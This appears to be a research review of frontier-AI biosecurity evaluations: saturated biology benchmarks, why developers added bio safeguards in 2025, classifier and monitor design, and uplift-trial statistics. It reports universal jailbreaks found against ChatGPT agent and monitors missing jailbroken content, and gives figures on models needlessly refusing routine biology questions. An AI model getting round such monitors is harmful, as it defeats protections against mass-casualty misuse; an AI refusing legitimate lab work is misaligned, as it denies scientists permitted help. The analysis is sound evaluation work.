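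*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question gives the most information when its difficulty is close to the model's ability and its discrimination, or how well it separates strong models from weak ones, is high. A useful question can therefore become useless for the next generation of models. A wrong answer key would usually show up as low discrimination, because strong models would fail the question about as often as weak ones. Researchers can therefore look for the errors Justen suspected among the questions with low discrimination.

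Ellison and colleagues found that many of the biology tasks are no longer informative, but that what they call a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter for real-world risk. RAND's published summary doesn't include the number of tasks in each group or the tests they come from, so it is unclear, for instance, how many of VCT's questions still separate models.

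Research on AI safety tests suggests how much redundancy a test can contain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same methods to 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions about harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness. Three tests of 25 questions each were enough to recover the three underlying traits. Biology tests may be less redundant, since a virologist can know one technique and not another.

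RAND's finding suggests that models can improve even when their total scores stay flat. If they are improving mainly on hard tasks, an average over many easy ones will understate the change, as in the baking example. The finding is less informative about danger. Item response theory measures how difficult a task is for the models that took the test, not whether it would hinder a person trying to make a weapon. Ellison and colleagues paired the statistics with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, and their summary describes the relevance to real-world risk as theorised. An easy task that every model passes may matter just as much as a hard one, because it could have been the step that stopped an amateur.

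### Saturated in which sense?

The word means different things for different tests.

| Test | Close to full marks? | Above the experts? | Separates the leading models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, biology part | Levelled off below 100% | Yes | Hardly |
| LAB-Bench, main parts | Close on several | Yes, on most | Hardly |
| VCT | No, about 61% | Yes | By a few points |
| HPCT | No, 64.7% for GPT-5.5 | Yes | Barely |
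| MBCT | No, 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Unclear |
| World-Class Biology | No, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes, though unevenly |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026), a study of 60 AI tests, defines a test as saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. WMDP and LAB-Bench meet that definition or come very close. HPCT may soon meet it too, even though its scores are far below 100%. In Reflection's own runs for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on HPCT. VCT does not meet the definition yet, although its top two models are now level.

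Recent results are also less uniform than the VCT series suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on HPCT but scored lower on MBCT and World-Class Biology. SecureBio describes the changes since earlier models as mixed, without a distinct step up. Scores on World-Class Biology have been uneven for some time. GPT-5.5 scored below three older OpenAI models, all of which refused more questions, and then GPT-5.6 Sol set a record. A few lower scores could come from changes in training priorities or settings, and they are too recent to establish a plateau.

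The best models outscore the experts on nearly every test in the table, which makes the tests less useful for judging risk at the top end. That includes World-Class Biology, which SecureBio built to detect when a model could stand in for a scientist with rare expertise. Experts score under 15% on it, according to Ben Mueller's part of a SecureBio post he wrote with Seth Donoughe. In his own part, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe points out that experts write the questions and check the answers, so once models outperform the best experts, nobody can supply a reliable answer key, a limit that harder questions of the same kind won't remove.

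A low score can still count as evidence that a weaker model isn't dangerous, but the gap between weaker models and experts is narrowing. The coding model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* did no better than other open-source models, yet it already scored about as well as the experts.

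## Why did developers adopt stronger safeguards without proof that they were needed?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, though none claimed to know that its model had reached the threshold that required them. Developers could no longer use low scores on question tests to show that a model was below the threshold, because even older models outscored experts on several of those tests. But high scores had little direct role in the decisions, and Anthropic had committed to the safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them.

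### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Most of the tests in the system card for the two models are rule-out tests. A few are rule-in tests, on which a high score would be positive evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. The table shows the results for the question tests and two long virology tasks.

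| Test | Score that would raise concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 22.1% | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three | Approaching human level |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology task 1 | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

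Scores on the question tests can't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Both beat the virologists on VCT, but so had the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. On the weapons questions, written by the consultancy Deloitte, the two new models tied, one question below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers.

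The gap was much wider on the virology tasks, in which a model uses software tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would have ruled out the dangerous capability, and a score between 50% and 80% meant more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored above 80% on one task. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both, so these tasks did not rule out the capability in that model either. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 based on the wider evidence, including the view of Deloitte's biosecurity specialists that it performed much like its predecessor.

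The same specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many people. Several outside testers thought it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In an uplift trial, Opus 4's result was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but too close to the limit for the company to rule out the danger.

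Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4. It had not determined that the model passed the threshold, and it called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action".

Anthropic had largely made this decision earlier. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply the protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were needed. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice refining them. A company that has already built safeguards needs much less evidence to switch them on than one that would have to delay a release to build them.

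Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 safeguards at long, repeated help with making a weapon and was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up. Its main tool is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups (prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless) and generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

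Slower systems review conversations afterwards. A bug bounty pays people who report universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files would take long enough for someone to notice.

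### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can search the web, operate websites and run code for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High in biological risk. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

The agent's scores on question sets did little to justify the new rating. On OpenAI's virology set, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, and even GPT-4o scored above the experts' average. On the open-ended ProtocolQA, the agent beat OpenAI's other models but scored below the median scientist. On the tacit knowledge set, it scored between the two expert baselines, as did every other model in the comparison.

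The agent's advantage was in finding and combining sources. SecureBio gave it ten World-Class Biology questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 VCT questions that o3 usually failed, the agent did no better than o3. The samples are tiny, and SecureBio chose questions that were hard for o3 in particular, so the gain on World-Class Biology is weak evidence of a general improvement.

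OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that had its safety training removed. The experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, mainly for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI based its case for the High rating on cumulative progress. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of small improvements can take a model past the threshold. A company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a change large enough to make it act. Anthropic had a similar worry about one of its tests for the higher threshold, and warned of a "frog-boiling effect" that can hide when a model crosses a threshold.

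For the release, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. A fast classifier screens all of the agent's traffic for anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged content is safe to show. OpenAI bans users who try to make biological threats and may report extreme cases to law enforcement. Outside specialists had also raised the danger of the agent helping experts who work with known threats. The safeguards cover this too, although it falls outside the novice threshold.

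### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level to warn the company that a model may be approaching that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. The company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, and said it needed more evaluation to decide.

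Deep Think outscored earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry question set Google reported, including an early version of VCT. But Google said the knowledge these questions test is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It said it based its finding mainly on the model's general capabilities and the results of red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model.

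Google had 15 specialists, eight from inside the company and seven from outside, work through attack scenarios. It then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with Deep Think, and how much time the model would save. They estimated that it gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process compared with web searches, though they differed on how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place. The opinions of 15 people are limited evidence, but they address uplift more directly than a score on a question test does. Other outside testers noted occasional mistakes in the model's answers that only an expert would recognise.

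Google responded by blocking dangerous answers and limiting how much each person can use the model. Automated systems review usage, people check what those systems flag, and Google can close abusive accounts. It did not need to add protection for the model's weights, because its existing security met the standard its framework set for this level.

### Choosing between two errors

A company that can't tell whether its model needs stronger safeguards can add them and remove them later if they prove unnecessary, as Anthropic said it might do with Opus 4. Unneeded safeguards cost money and frustrate legitimate users. But if the company releases a dangerous model with too little protection, someone may use it to kill many people, and the company can't undo that.

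A simple rule captures the choice. Let p be the chance that the model has reached the threshold, M the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and N the cost of safeguards if it hasn't. Safeguards are worth adopting when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 19 times N. The two sides are then equal at p = 5%, so the company should adopt safeguards whenever it puts the chance above 5%, even if it believes the model is probably harmless.

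The rule also shows why losing a rule-out test matters so much. Suppose the company first estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, then gives it a question test that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time. How much the result changes that estimate depends on how often harmless models also pass.

| | Harmless models pass 30% of the time | Harmless models pass 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
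| Chance of danger after a fail | 1.8% | 20% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 44% | 20% |

When most harmless models fail the test, a fail lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to 1.8%, and the company can safely use its ordinary safeguards. When nearly every model passes, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%. A pass is then not evidence of danger, but the company no longer gets a fail, the only result that could have brought the estimate below 5%.

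When models did worse than biologists, anyone who wanted stronger safeguards had to explain how a model that knew less than a specialist could be dangerous. Once models pass these tests, the burden of proof shifts to those who want to keep the ordinary safeguards, who have to find new evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy already put the burden there by allowing the ordinary safeguards only for models well short of a threshold.

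If M is large enough, this argument justifies stronger safeguards for almost any model, even one with only a tiny chance of being dangerous. Anthropic did not take the argument that far in 2025. Sonnet 4 also beat the virologists on VCT, but it kept its ordinary safeguards because the company judged that the rest of the evidence put it below the threshold. That judgment relied on specialists and small trials for reassurance that question tests had once provided more easily.

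The argument also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, M falls by half, and the break-even chance in the example rises from 5% to about 10%. Tests found gaps in them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The research group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing, though it thought the product was more resistant to biological misuse than comparable models it had tested.

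### How the precaution became routine

All three companies kept safeguards on later models, although they reached different conclusions about the thresholds.

| Company | Position in 2025 | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the novice threshold | Treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached it, but is not certain |
| OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence | Treats later models as High, including small ones |
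| Google DeepMind | Could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level | Says that Deep Think had not reached it |

Google DeepMind dropped its doubt about Deep Think within four months. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states in a single sentence that later analysis "confirmed" that Deep Think had not met the critical level, without explaining the analysis. The report also places the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on LAB-Bench and about the same on VCT.

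A change of definition may partly explain the lower rating. In August, the critical level meant a substantial increase in a person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. By November, it required uplift that would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google considers the new framework better calibrated to real-world harm. Its red-teamers also found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and left out details that an attacker would need. Because the definition and the model both changed, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Google still kept its safeguards as a precaution.

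Anthropic has not explicitly confirmed or withdrawn its original doubt. In 2025 it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold. By 2026 it was treating Opus 5 as past the novice threshold, renamed CB-1, though it still wasn't fully confident. The uncertainty of May 2025 had lasted more than a year, but in practice the safeguards were no longer provisional.

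OpenAI soon repeated this precaution with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It treated the reasoning version as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and again said that it lacked definitive evidence. By July 2026 the rating was no longer limited to the company's most powerful model. It covered all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI still adapts the safeguards to each model. It gave Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, additional classifiers that can interrupt an unsafe answer.

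A provisional safeguard might become permanent because a company would have to show that the model is below the threshold to remove it, and the cheapest tests for this no longer work. By the time a better test is ready, the company has usually released a more capable model, and the old one's status matters less. Keeping a classifier also costs less than building the first one.

Later evidence may also justify the precaution. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the mark OpenAI set for a High rating on most of its evaluations, which supports the rating more strongly than the small, cumulative gains OpenAI cited for ChatGPT agent. These results still don't show that a novice could make a weapon.

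Anthropic could face the same problem again at the next threshold. It could release Opus 4 under ASL-3 only because it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, which applied to models that could help state weapons programmes. One of the tests for that level, a set of creative biology questions from SecureBio, was already hard to interpret. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, and Opus 4 averaged 45%. Nobody had established what score would be dangerous, so Anthropic mainly checked whether Opus 4 had improved much on its predecessor. Anthropic placed Opus 5 below CB-2, the current expert threshold. If it can no longer do so for a future model, the argument it used in May 2025 would favour CB-2 protections as well.

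### Was the evidence too thin?

None of the companies showed that its model would help an amateur make a weapon. Ho and Berg examined the question a few weeks after the release of Opus 4 and agreed that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that one would. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified", because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing available ruled it out. Weak evidence of danger can be enough to justify a filter on a narrow range of biology requests, even though it would be a poor reason to ban a model.

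Ho and Berg were more critical of how little outsiders could check. Companies published so few details of their private tests that readers mostly had to take the results on trust. Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have an incentive to understate danger, since a dangerous model brings extra work and delay. A company's admission that it can't rule out a danger is therefore somewhat more believable than a claim that its model is safe, but the admission doesn't help readers judge whether the safeguards were necessary.

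*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, observed that the product performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 in April without the High rating it gave ChatGPT agent in July. If the two were about equally capable, they should have had the same rating, and OpenAI had been either too relaxed in April or too strict in July.

OpenAI's best justification for the stronger safeguards is that the agent could find and combine obscure sources, which SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious user. But the gap between the agent and o3 was small on most tests, which suggests that o3 was close enough to the threshold to deserve similar caution. OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, so the timing may partly reflect when they were ready.

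NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more favourable. Its *Risky Business* called OpenAI's classification of the agent a "significant step" that put safety and security first. But the usefulness of a cautious rating depends on the protection that comes with it. *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own security standard for High models, and argued that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

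### What the safeguards cost biologists

Scientists routinely make many of the requests that could help an attacker, so a filter that blocks more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. OpenAI measured both missed dangerous requests and false alarms for ChatGPT agent's two monitors.

| Monitor | Share of target content caught | Share of flagged content that was on target |
| --- | --- | --- |
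| Biology classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI's reasoning monitor controls which content a user sees. OpenAI tested it on hard cases, including many borderline questions and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. The monitor missed about 16 of every 100 dangerous items, and about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were acceptable. Error rates in normal use are probably lower because the test cases were unusually hard. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous items, just as developers accepted safeguards that might be unnecessary rather than risk lacking ones they needed.

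Other measurements also suggest that the safeguards hinder harmless use. Sixteen testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions about the agent, including 25 reports that it had been too cautious in a harmless conversation. Google found that Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe, which it attributed to needless refusals, though this figure covers all subjects. Most strikingly, Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on MBCT, which covers routine laboratory methods.

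None of these figures measures how often models refuse working biologists' requests. Testers deliberately look for problems, and exam questions are not a sample of laboratory work. A useful measurement would use a random sample of real biology conversations, with specialists judging which refusals were unnecessary.

The companies' main remedy is to relax the safeguards for users they trust. From the start of ASL-3, Anthropic offered exemptions from some of its classifiers to organisations it already had a relationship with. It first checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules. It kept monitoring them and could switch the classifiers back on. OpenAI announced a similar programme alongside ChatGPT agent. Approved customers would get detailed answers on dual-use biology but still no help with weapons.

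Organisations that OpenAI approves get GPT-Rosalind-6, which refused about two-thirds fewer questions than GPT-6 Astra on the company's biological-risk test. A student, or a scientist working without an institution, would find it much harder to qualify. Trusted access also moves some of the risk to customers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the agent's safety would depend partly on how well customers protected their access.

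## What did the developers' own uplift trials find?

In Anthropic's uplift trials, people with access to Claude wrote better plans and protocols than people with only the internet. However, Anthropic has not reported any plan or protocol free of serious errors. The trials also involved few people, and Anthropic has changed the conditions and thresholds between rounds.

### Planning a weapon with Claude Opus 4

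For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the main steps.

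| Group | Average score | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

The uplift figure is the average score of a group with Claude divided by the control group's average score. All participants, with or without Claude, had critical failures in their plans, meaning errors that graders judged would probably make the whole procedure fail.

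Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was close to the lower limit, which was part of the reason for Anthropic's precaution.

The small size of the groups supports that caution. Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8× to 3.6×, which includes the 2.8× limit. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2× to 2.5×, entirely below the limit. Under these assumptions, the trial gave Anthropic a reason to treat the two models differently, which the question tests had not. But Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, so the measured uplift of 1.70× may be too low for the released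 model.

### Why nobody could reach the 5× threshold

Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores are capped at 100%, even a perfect plan would give only a 4× uplift, and no model could have reached the threshold for significant risk. They acknowledged that scores might go above 100%, because Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range.

Anthropic also stated the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but gave no formula. Ho and Berg suggested that it might be the gain over the control group divided by the score of the group with the model. This formula fits, since an uplift of 5× gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. But a perfect score in this trial would give only (100 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.75, so under this formula the threshold was also impossible to reach.

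The most likely explanation is that Anthropic did not design the thresholds for rubric scores. It derived them from an analysis of real threats, then adopted a "similar" threshold for the written trial even though it considered such trials much weaker proxies. A fivefold increase makes sense for an attacker's chance of success, which could rise from 1% to 5%, but a score that starts at 25% can't increase fivefold without exceeding 100%.

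Rubric scores also don't convert directly into chances of success. A plan that scores 63% may fail because of one critical error, just as a plan that scores 25% may. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

The way a trial is marked can also change the uplift figure. Deloitte updated its rubric between rounds, and under the new version the earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an uplift of 1.53×. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing a full rubric might reveal dangerous information, but said that publishing the range of possible scores would not.

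Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls these trials "imperfect proxies" that leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It argues that the trials still make it plausible that AI could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift.

### Biologists write a virology protocol

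By November 2025, Anthropic had stopped listing the planning trial among its biology tests. Opus 4.5, released that month, already had ASL-3 safeguards, and it was harder to determine whether the model could substantially help a state weapons programme.

Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed both the trial and the rubric. Anthropic registered two results in advance as important signals of growing capability: an uplift of more than 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 among people with the model.

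| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Control group's score (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Uplift | 1.32× | 1.82× | 1.97× |
| Average critical failures with the model | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

The control scores in the table come from dividing each score by its uplift. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the 2× signal and missed the other signal by 1.3 failures. Anthropic called both signals highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It also said it might change them as it learned more.

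The results still influenced Anthropic's verdict. It judged that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, its higher threshold at the time, but said the case was less clear than it would have liked. It called the trial the most notable biology result and warned that clearly ruling out CBRN-4 might soon be difficult or impossible. Its uncertainty also came from knowing little about what state weapons programmes can already do, partly because information about them is restricted.

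### What a longer trial does to the ratio

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time probably helped the people without a model too, since their average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34.

Dividing Opus 4.5's score by the earlier control score gives a much larger uplift:

0.668 ÷ 0.274 = 2.44

That would have passed the 2× signal easily, but the comparison isn't valid. The people with Opus 4.5 had twice as long as the earlier control group, so the ratio credits the model with whatever they gained from the extra time. The figure also splits into two parts:

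2.44 = 1.24 × 1.97

The 1.24 is the difference between the two control groups, neither of which had access to a model. It may reflect the extra time, a different mix of people or both. Anthropic reported the 1.97, which is the only figure that compares people who worked under the same conditions.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the ratio. If scores can't exceed 1, the largest possible uplift is 1 divided by the control score, so a rise in the control score from 0.274 to 0.339 lowers the maximum from about 3.7× to 2.9×. It also raises the score needed for an uplift of 2× from about 0.55 to 0.68. If the control group scored 0.6, an uplift of 2× would be impossible, however good the model was.

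Giving everyone more time can therefore make a 2× threshold harder to reach, even though a real attacker would also benefit from more time. Opus 4.5 missed the threshold by one hundredth of a point on the rubric. The trial was too small for that gap to justify treating 1.97× differently from 2.01×.

The progress looks larger when the same results are expressed in other ways. One is the share of the gap between the control group's score and a perfect score that the model closed, which is the formula Justen used to compare models with experts.

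| | Uplift ratio | Gain over control | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32× | 0.10 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82× | 0.22 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97× | 0.33 | 50% |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, but the gain over the control group rose by almost half. None of these is the correct measure of danger, but the count of critical failures is easier to interpret because it has a natural target of zero and does not depend on the control group.

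### A higher bar, and a model that would have cleared the old one

In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the trial with Opus 4.6 and a three-day limit. The result would now cause concern only if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, instead of 4.5. Anthropic said the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when turning a complex protocol into physical work. It no longer mentioned the 2× uplift signal when describing the threshold.

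| | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Three days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

People using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than people using Opus 4.5, although the two models had scored almost the same on VCT. Anthropic suggested that the different time limits might explain some of the difference. Chance could also explain some of it.

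The table also shows an unexplained change in Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5, from a score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures to 0.61 and 5.6 three months later. The Opus 4 figures changed only by rounding. If the control score stayed at 0.339, the new score would reduce Opus 4.5's uplift from 1.97× to about 1.80×, slightly below that of Opus 4. The control score may have changed too, so the revised uplift is uncertain. Either way, the change in Opus 4.5's score is larger than the gap that had separated it from the 2× signal.

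There is a reasonable argument for the new threshold. Suppose a protocol could fail at any of 18 points, and each failure is independent of the others.

| Average critical failures | Chance of failure at each point | Chance of a protocol with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 25% | 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.6% |
| 1.8 | 10% | 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15% |

Under these assumptions, a group at the old threshold of 4.5 failures would produce a workable protocol about once in 180 attempts, and a group at the new threshold about once in seven. The old threshold therefore gives a very early warning. In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent, because a skilled participant avoids many of them at once, so a group that averages 4.5 failures could include one person with none.

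*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. This would have met Anthropic's original signal but was well short of the new one. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about the model, gives an average of 11.6 for the internet-only group, so the model's help apparently prevented nearly two-thirds of the failures. Secondary accounts give different scores for the control group, so any uplift ratio for this trial would be unreliable.

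Anthropic announced the new threshold two months before it published the Mythos Preview results, and it had warned in November that it might revise the old one. That makes it less likely that the company moved the threshold to excuse this model. However, setting a threshold in advance is meant to stop a company from deciding later what counts as worrying, and it does little to prevent that if the company can raise the threshold whenever models get close.

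The summary also reports that Mythos Preview achieved the highest average score, 0.68, when it ran as an agent, working through the task itself with software tools. If so, a trial of people using a model may understate what an attacker could get by handing the model the whole task. According to the summary, nobody produced a complete protocol.

### Can a model supply the ideas?

In the virology trial, participants work out how to reconstruct a virus that scientists have already described. A novel weapon would also require original ideas, and Anthropic has run two trials that test for them.

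In the creative biology trial for Opus 4.6, twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some had the model and the others had only the internet. Several experts graded each report independently. Anthropic registered in advance that it would consider the result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded.

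The people with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model speeds up research and brainstorming but does not yet provide creative ideas beyond what specialists know.

Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in this trial. This is weak evidence about whether the newer model was more helpful, because a trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. If the ± figures in the 2025 planning trial are standard deviations, that would be about 17 percentage points. Real improvements from one model to the next could easily be smaller.

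For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios and had the scenarios assessed for feasibility. All of the graduates' plans had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced when it ran as an agent, but experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model multiplies skills people already have.

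The main problem with uplift ratios is that twice a poor score can still be a poor score. Comparing results with those of experts avoids this, because a result at the level of a world-class specialist would bear directly on whether a model could replace one. However, the conclusion then depends heavily on how many experts took part and how consistently they graded.

Small differences between the tested and released models add more uncertainty. Trials take so long that Anthropic ran those for Mythos Preview on an earlier version without safeguards. It used automated tests to argue that this version had abilities comparable to the released model's, so interpreting the trial results still depends on those tests.

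### From trial results to verdicts

When Anthropic published these results in April 2026, it judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. At the time, the policy defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that many models already met that definition if it was read very literally, because they make people more productive in general. It said it meant a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording.

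In 2025 Anthropic used the virology trial to judge whether a model had reached the higher threshold. For Mythos Preview, it instead discussed the improved result alongside tests of knowledge about known weapons, and noted that the virus was a published one. The evidence that the model had not reached CB-2 came mainly from the scenario trial and from experts who questioned the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 as well, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. That would have come close to meeting the threshold as worded in April, but the May definition required a model to substitute for scarce experts.

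*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong forum post, agreed that this later model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but objected that the verdict depended too much on the subjective judgment of a few people. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to assess other risks.

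An outside check need not expose dangerous details. The review suggested that an assessor could read the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish only conclusions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. The assessor could also check the grading and explain discrepancies such as the two scores for Opus 4.5.

### Trials at other companies

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial on biological weapons. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A month earlier, Ho and Berg had reached a similar conclusion about the leading models of the time, but they noted older trials of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.

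OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024. It had 100 participants, many more than Anthropic's trials. Half were biologists with PhDs and half were students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to the focus on averages. He found that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it. This is weak evidence, because if GPT-4 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time. But a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe, so Marcus's broader point that the best result in each group may matter more than the average also applies to Anthropic's trials.

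Readers also can't use the published results to rank the companies' models. Ho and Berg noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial, even though it was about as capable overall as Opus 4. A fair comparison would need a single trial that randomly assigned participants to models from different companies and gave everyone the same task, time limit and graders.

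## Do novices with a model perform as the test scores suggest?

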